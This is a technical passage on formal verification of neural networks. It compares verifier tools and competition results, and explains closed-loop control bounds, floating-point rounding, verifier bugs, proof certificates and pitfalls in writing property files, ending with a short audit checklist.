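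The choice of tool matters most for networks with activation functions other than ReLU, because several verifiers handle only ReLU. On a 2025 power grid benchmark that included sigmoids, sines and cosines, α,β-CROWN settled 63 of the 69 instances, compared with 39 for PyRAT and 17 for NNV. Networks that use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1, need a different kind of search because the function's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. On a benchmark of such networks for recognising traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 43 of 45 instances but no proofs, and no other tool is listed in the results.

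Some verifiers perform well without a graphics processor, although the highest-ranked tools use one. PyRAT came third in 2025 on a machine without one. On the same type of machine, nnenum solved every ACAS Xu instance and 15 of 18 instances on a very large image network. Licences can be a bigger obstacle. α,β-CROWN needs the commercial solver Gurobi for some benchmarks, CORA and NNV need MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed-source but free for academic research. nnenum and n2v require no paid software.

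### Controllers in a closed loop

A controller's output changes the state of a machine, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. The property usually covers many such steps, for example that a vehicle never enters an unsafe area. Bounding the controller and the machine separately can make the bounds far too loose. Suppose the next state is s + u and the controller outputs u = −s/2, so the state halves at every step. If s starts in [−1, 1], separate intervals for s and u put the next state in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the interval is about [−58, 58], while the true range is about [−0.001, 0.001].

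Akinwande and colleagues describe two families of tools for these systems. One encodes the controller and the machine's equations as a single problem for an exact solver, which is precise but too slow for large networks. The other propagates bounds step by step and loses too much precision. Their tool, CLIPPER, connects all the steps in a single graph and propagates linear bounds through it, so related terms can still cancel.

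An ordinary verifier is sometimes enough to prove that a system stays safe forever. The 12-instance benchmark on control systems contains networks that certify safety with a condition on a single step. Roughly, every state that the certificate accepts must be safe and must lead to another accepted state. If this always holds, the system stays safe forever, so the verifier doesn't have to bound a long sequence of steps. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 instances in 2026. However, these benchmarks have at most six state variables, and the proof depends on the model of the machine. In a related quadrotor benchmark, a small trained network replaces the real equations of motion, so the proof doesn't cover the aircraft itself.

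### When to change the settings

A lower bound can stop rising during gradient ascent for two reasons. If it jumps up and down, the steps are too large. If it is flat and still negative, it is probably close to the best bound that adjusting the slopes can give. On property A, for example, taking more steps does not help, and the verifier should split or add joint constraints instead.

The queue of unsettled subproblems is also informative. Every unsettled subproblem produces two new ones. If the verifier settles a share p of those it bounds, each round multiplies the queue by

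2(1 − p).

The queue therefore shrinks only if the verifier settles more than half of the new subproblems. At 40%, the queue grows by a factor of about 38 in 20 rounds. At 60%, a queue of 10,000 is empty after about 42 rounds. The share settled usually rises as the subproblems get smaller, so early growth is normal. If the share is still below half after many rounds, more computing time alone is unlikely to help. The user can try a better rule for choosing splits, tighter bounds in each subproblem, or a switch between input and neuron splits.

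If spurious counterexamples keep appearing in the same place, it is worth checking the real network's margin there. A margin well above zero means the relaxation is loose at that point, so splitting the neuron with the largest gap there should help. A margin close to zero means the property has almost no slack. Property A had this problem, and halving the inputs went on forever, but splitting one neuron was enough. If the user can accept a slightly weaker limit, the proof may become much easier. If the margin falls from one spurious counterexample to the next, a gradient search from the latest one may find a real one.

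### How large a network can be

The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. These are α,β-CROWN's results on four image benchmarks in 2025:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

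VGG16, an image classifier, is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 instance. But some of those instances allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Most neurons stay stable when the input set is small, even if the network is large.

The certified-training networks are more informative about changes to every pixel. On small colour photographs, α,β-CROWN proved one of them correct and robust for 66% of test images when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, and another for 35% at 8/255. Across all six networks, it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, and these timeouts took almost 35 days of computing time.

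These timeouts can affect which network looks safer. At 2/255, a wider version of the first network was more accurate (85.4% compared with 83.5%), but the verifier proved it robust on fewer images (60.3% compared with 66.0%). The verifier timed out on 14.3% of the properties for the wider network and 6.6% for the other. If all the images it timed out on were robust, the wider network would have the higher total (74.6% compared with 72.6%).

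Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to bound. Their attention layers multiply computed values and apply softmax, so verifiers need relaxations for much more than ReLU. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, use a simpler kind of normalisation than usual, and classify about 60% of photographs correctly. The winning verifier still could not decide three eighths of the properties for an input change of 1/255, though the benchmark's creators had removed the instances that simple bounds could prove.

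A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, is more than 90,000 times as large as these transformers. The competition contains nothing close to that size, though Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers that works towards verifying large GPT models.

The sentence classification benchmark is the closest to language models, but it doesn't verify one. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is then reduced to 30. The verifier checks only a small classifier, with 128 hidden neurons, that takes those 30 numbers as input. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box around the points produced by generated variations with the same meaning. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 instances and found counterexamples for the other 647. A proof covers every point in the box, but a paraphrase that nobody generated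 may lie outside it, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. Stating a useful property for a language model is therefore a separate problem from proving it.

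## Checking that a verdict can be trusted

Anyone can check a "violated" verdict by running the counterexample through the network, but a "proved" verdict has no counterexample to run, so its reliability depends on the verifier's code and arithmetic.

### Re-running a counterexample

The check should use the deployed network, because the verifier's own copy can produce slightly different outputs. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report that some tools gave counterexamples without outputs, or with outputs that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. The organisers ignored the tools' outputs and recomputed every output from the input.

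Such differences rarely matter unless the counterexample barely violates the property. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if the recomputed output violates the property exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the proof remains valid.

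The recomputed output is rounded too, so the verdict in a borderline case can still depend on the software version and the processor. This hardly matters for safety, because a margin that small offers no protection.

### How rounding breaks a proof

The formulas for bounds assume exact arithmetic, but computers keep only about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double precision. The resulting rounding errors can make a verifier accept a false property. Suppose a verifier keeps three digits and must check that a network's output, 0.335a + 0.669b, is at most 1, where a and b are hidden values between 0 and 1. The exact upper bound is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, so the verifier reports the property as proved, even though it is false if a and b can both reach 1 at the same time.

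Outward rounding prevents this false proof by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down, so the bound becomes 1.01. However, some true properties become unprovable. For example, the output never exceeds 1.005, but a bound of 1.01 is too loose to prove it. Splitting does not help here because the bound at a = b = 1 still rounds up to 1.01. The verifier needs more digits.

Outward rounding also slows the computation. Fast matrix routines for graphics processors generally don't let the programmer choose the direction of rounding, so the verifier has to widen each bound to allow for error instead. In single precision, the error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 0.00000006 times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 10, that limit is about 0.0006. The actual error is usually far smaller because individual errors partly cancel,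 but later layers can magnify it. A proof with a margin of 0.1 is therefore much safer than one with a margin of 0.0001. The deployed network also rounds its calculations, so careful verification allows for both sources of error.

In 2020, Henriksen and Lomuscio stated that DeepPoly was sound for floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic with a limited number of digits), but that Neurify, Marabou and their own tool, VeriNet, were not. They knew of no case where this unsoundness had caused trouble in robustness verification, although ReluVal's developers had reported in 2018 that Reluplex gave false results because of rounding. Researchers have since built networks on which rounding error makes a verifier return the wrong verdict.

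PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness. In 2025 they made the claim without restriction, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and entered the competition on a machine without a GPU. In their 2026 description, they limit the claim to CPU calculations, but they chose a machine with a GPU, so the claim doesn't cover any bounds computed on the GPU. The developers of the other twelve 2026 entrants don't make this claim in their descriptions.

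### Bugs in verifiers

A programming mistake can make a bound wrong by any amount, whereas rounding errors are usually tiny. Henriksen and Lomuscio found a bug in Neurify that could have produced incorrect results for convolutional networks. Neurify's 2018 results on these networks predate the fix, so they may contain errors.

A bug can also be in software that the verifier's developers did not write. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property in the vision transformer benchmark, but the α,β-CROWN team found that these results were unsound. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou passed these problems to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed where the developers expected counterexamples.

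The 2026 results show a similar pattern. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more. Nobody has refuted any of ACT's proofs, and it received full marks. But on the CIFAR100 image classifiers, ACT proved only 35 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 127, so ACT's transformer results need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

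A proof counts as correct unless another tool refutes it, so even an unsound method can earn points. On a 2026 image-generation benchmark with 21 problems, α,β-CROWN proved eight properties, refuted twelve and left one undecided. SobolBox bases its proofs only on sampling, but it received credit for nine, which must include the property α,β-CROWN left undecided.

Ladner and colleagues do publish a count of incorrect results, but it also includes missing or invalid counterexamples:

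| Tool | Penalties in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's developer blames its penalties on a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. Such a bug would not affect its proofs. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the sentence classification benchmark and the other eight on a benchmark with planted counterexamples. The totals do not show how many of the penalties were for false proofs. Without them, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth.

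### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

SoundnessBench, the 2024 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, addresses this gap with networks trained to contain counterexamples that attacks miss. Any proof for one of these 206 properties must be wrong. The benchmark also contains 260 ordinary properties with no planted counterexample, so that developers cannot simply assume every property is false. The false proofs, worked out from the published percentages, were:

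| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, neuron splits | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, input splits | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, neuron splits | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, input splits | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | None |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. An average pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the mean of the values inside it. Both tools used a library called auto_LiRPA, whose code assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. When the windows overlapped, the library silently returned wrong bounds. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Until then, a user who checked one tool against the other would have seen them agree on false proofs. SuperSimple uses the same library,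 so its agreement with α,β-CROWN is also weak evidence.

The clean results for PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou are less reassuring than they look, because a verifier that runs out of time cannot give a false proof. Neither tool supported the transformers, and neither proved any of the ordinary properties on the average pooling or tanh networks.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their benchmark by deliberately putting bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug shrank the input ranges and the hidden neurons' intervals by a fixed proportion, and another discarded a random share of the new subproblems. On the four networks they used, no false proof appeared until the intervals had shrunk by at least 26% or the verifier was discarding at least 38% of the subproblems. They present the results as evidence that the benchmark works, but it would have missed a bug that discarded a third of the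 subproblems.

The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark tests both verdicts. Its creator generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution, and encoded each as a ReLU network, using a method similar to the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. The correct verdict is therefore known for every network. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. However, each network has only one hidden layer, so this benchmark could not have exposed the pooling bug.

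Comparing the bounds with real runs can reveal smaller errors. ACT automatically runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within the computed bounds. In the running example, the pre-activation y − x lies in [−1, 1]. If a bug changed the computed interval to [−0.5, 1], one random input in eight would produce a value outside it, and 20 random inputs would expose the bug about 93% of the time. The final verdict might still be correct, so checking only verdicts could miss the bug.

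### Proofs that another program can check

A proof certificate makes a "proved" verdict checkable, as a counterexample does for a "violated" verdict. The verifier records enough of the proof for a separate, much simpler program to check it. For a proof that uses bounds, the certificate contains the slopes, the multipliers and the list of splits.

For property B (second output positive), the certificate is a single number, the slope α = 0.25 for h2. The checker confirms that α is between 0 and 1, substitutes the line αz for h2 and finds a lower bound of 0.1. This check doesn't depend on how gradient ascent found the slope, so rounding errors in the ascent don't make the bound invalid. If the ascent had stopped at 0.2500001, the checker would get a bound of 0.0999999, which still proves the property. For property A (first output at most 1), the certificate splits h2 into its active and inactive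 cases. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and that the output is at most 1 in each.

Larger networks need longer certificates, because every upper line depends on a hidden neuron's interval, which must also be justified. If the verifier uses separate slopes for each bound on each hidden neuron of an ACAS Xu network, each subproblem has up to 75,000 slopes. Storing that many in single precision takes 300 kilobytes per subproblem, or 3 gigabytes for 10,000 subproblems. If all subproblems share the hidden bounds from the start of the run, each needs only about 300 slopes plus its multipliers, and the slopes for all 10,000 take 12 megabytes. However, sharing makes the bounds looser and probably increases the number of subproblems.

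Checking should take less work than searching, because the checker back-substitutes once for each final subproblem, while the verifier also bounded the subproblems it later split. If the verifier takes ten gradient steps per subproblem, it does about 20 times as many back-substitutions as the checker. But exact fractions are much slower than ordinary computer arithmetic and could cancel this advantage. Outward rounding would take the checker less computation.

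Certificates are not yet standard. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal. They cite work from 2022, 2025 and 2026 on producing certificates, the most recent by NeuralSAT's developers. Zhou and colleagues point out that the 2022 method works with only one verifier, so it cannot be used to test the others.

Another approach is to prove the verifier's code correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. None of the 2026 entrants' descriptions mentions such a proof. Proving all of α,β-CROWN correct would be a huge task, since it relies on graphics-processor libraries and sometimes on Gurobi, and its developers add new methods every year. Proving a small certificate checker correct is more realistic. Developers could then change the verifier freely, or have an AI tool write it, as with Vibecheck, and certificates that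 passed the check would be just as trustworthy.

### When the proof answers the wrong question

Even a correct proof covers only the property and network in the files. Competition files describe the counterexample rather than the desired behaviour, so property A appears as "first output greater than 1". If someone writes "at least 1" instead, the input x = y = 1 becomes a counterexample and the verdict changes. If someone swaps the ends of an input range, the set contains no inputs, so every property holds trivially.

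Tools can also interpret the same file differently. The first version of the VNN-LIB property format had no precise grammar, so every team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different syntax. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

A property may be written correctly and still describe safety poorly. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, argue that dividing outputs into only safe and unsafe often makes properties too strict or too permissive. In their example, a robot reads road signs, and the bounds cannot rule out that it confuses "stop" with "yield". An ordinary verifier would have to refine its bounds or return "unknown". Their method groups the two signs as safety-critical and proves that the robot never mistakes either for an ordinary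 sign.

This is more informative and can take less computation. But a robot that treats a stop sign as a yield sign may drive on when it should stop. The weaker property is enough only if the robot responds cautiously to every sign in the group, for example by always stopping. Marzari and colleagues accept that the grouping depends on the analyst's judgement.

The input set can leave out most of what the system will encounter. In the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, an indoor robot has to recognise objects when its camera moves. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but these cover only tiny movements, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A moving robot exceeds these limits almost immediately, and the proofs don't cover new lighting or a dirty lens.

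Finally, the deployed model may differ from the verified file. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits to make a network smaller and faster. Rounding the example network's weights and biases to multiples of 0.25 would change only the second output's bias, from 0.1 to 0. That output would then be 0 whenever x = y, so property B would fail. Preprocessing can cause the same kind of error, for instance if the verifier assumed brightness values from 0 to 1 but the camera supplies values from 0 to 255.

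### A short audit

- Run every counterexample on the deployed system and record its margin.
- Record the margin and number format of every proof, and repeat those with small margins in double precision.
- Give the verifier a property that is known to be false, such as property A with a limit of 0.9, and confirm that it finds a counterexample.
- Run the network on a few thousand random inputs from the set and compare the neurons' values with the bounds.
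- Repeat important proofs with a tool that uses a different bound library and solver.
- Ask someone who knows the application to check the property file, including its units and inequality signs.
- List the conditions that the input set leaves out, and decide what the system should do when it meets them.
- Confirm that the verified and deployed files are identical, and verify again after any retraining, conversion or compression.
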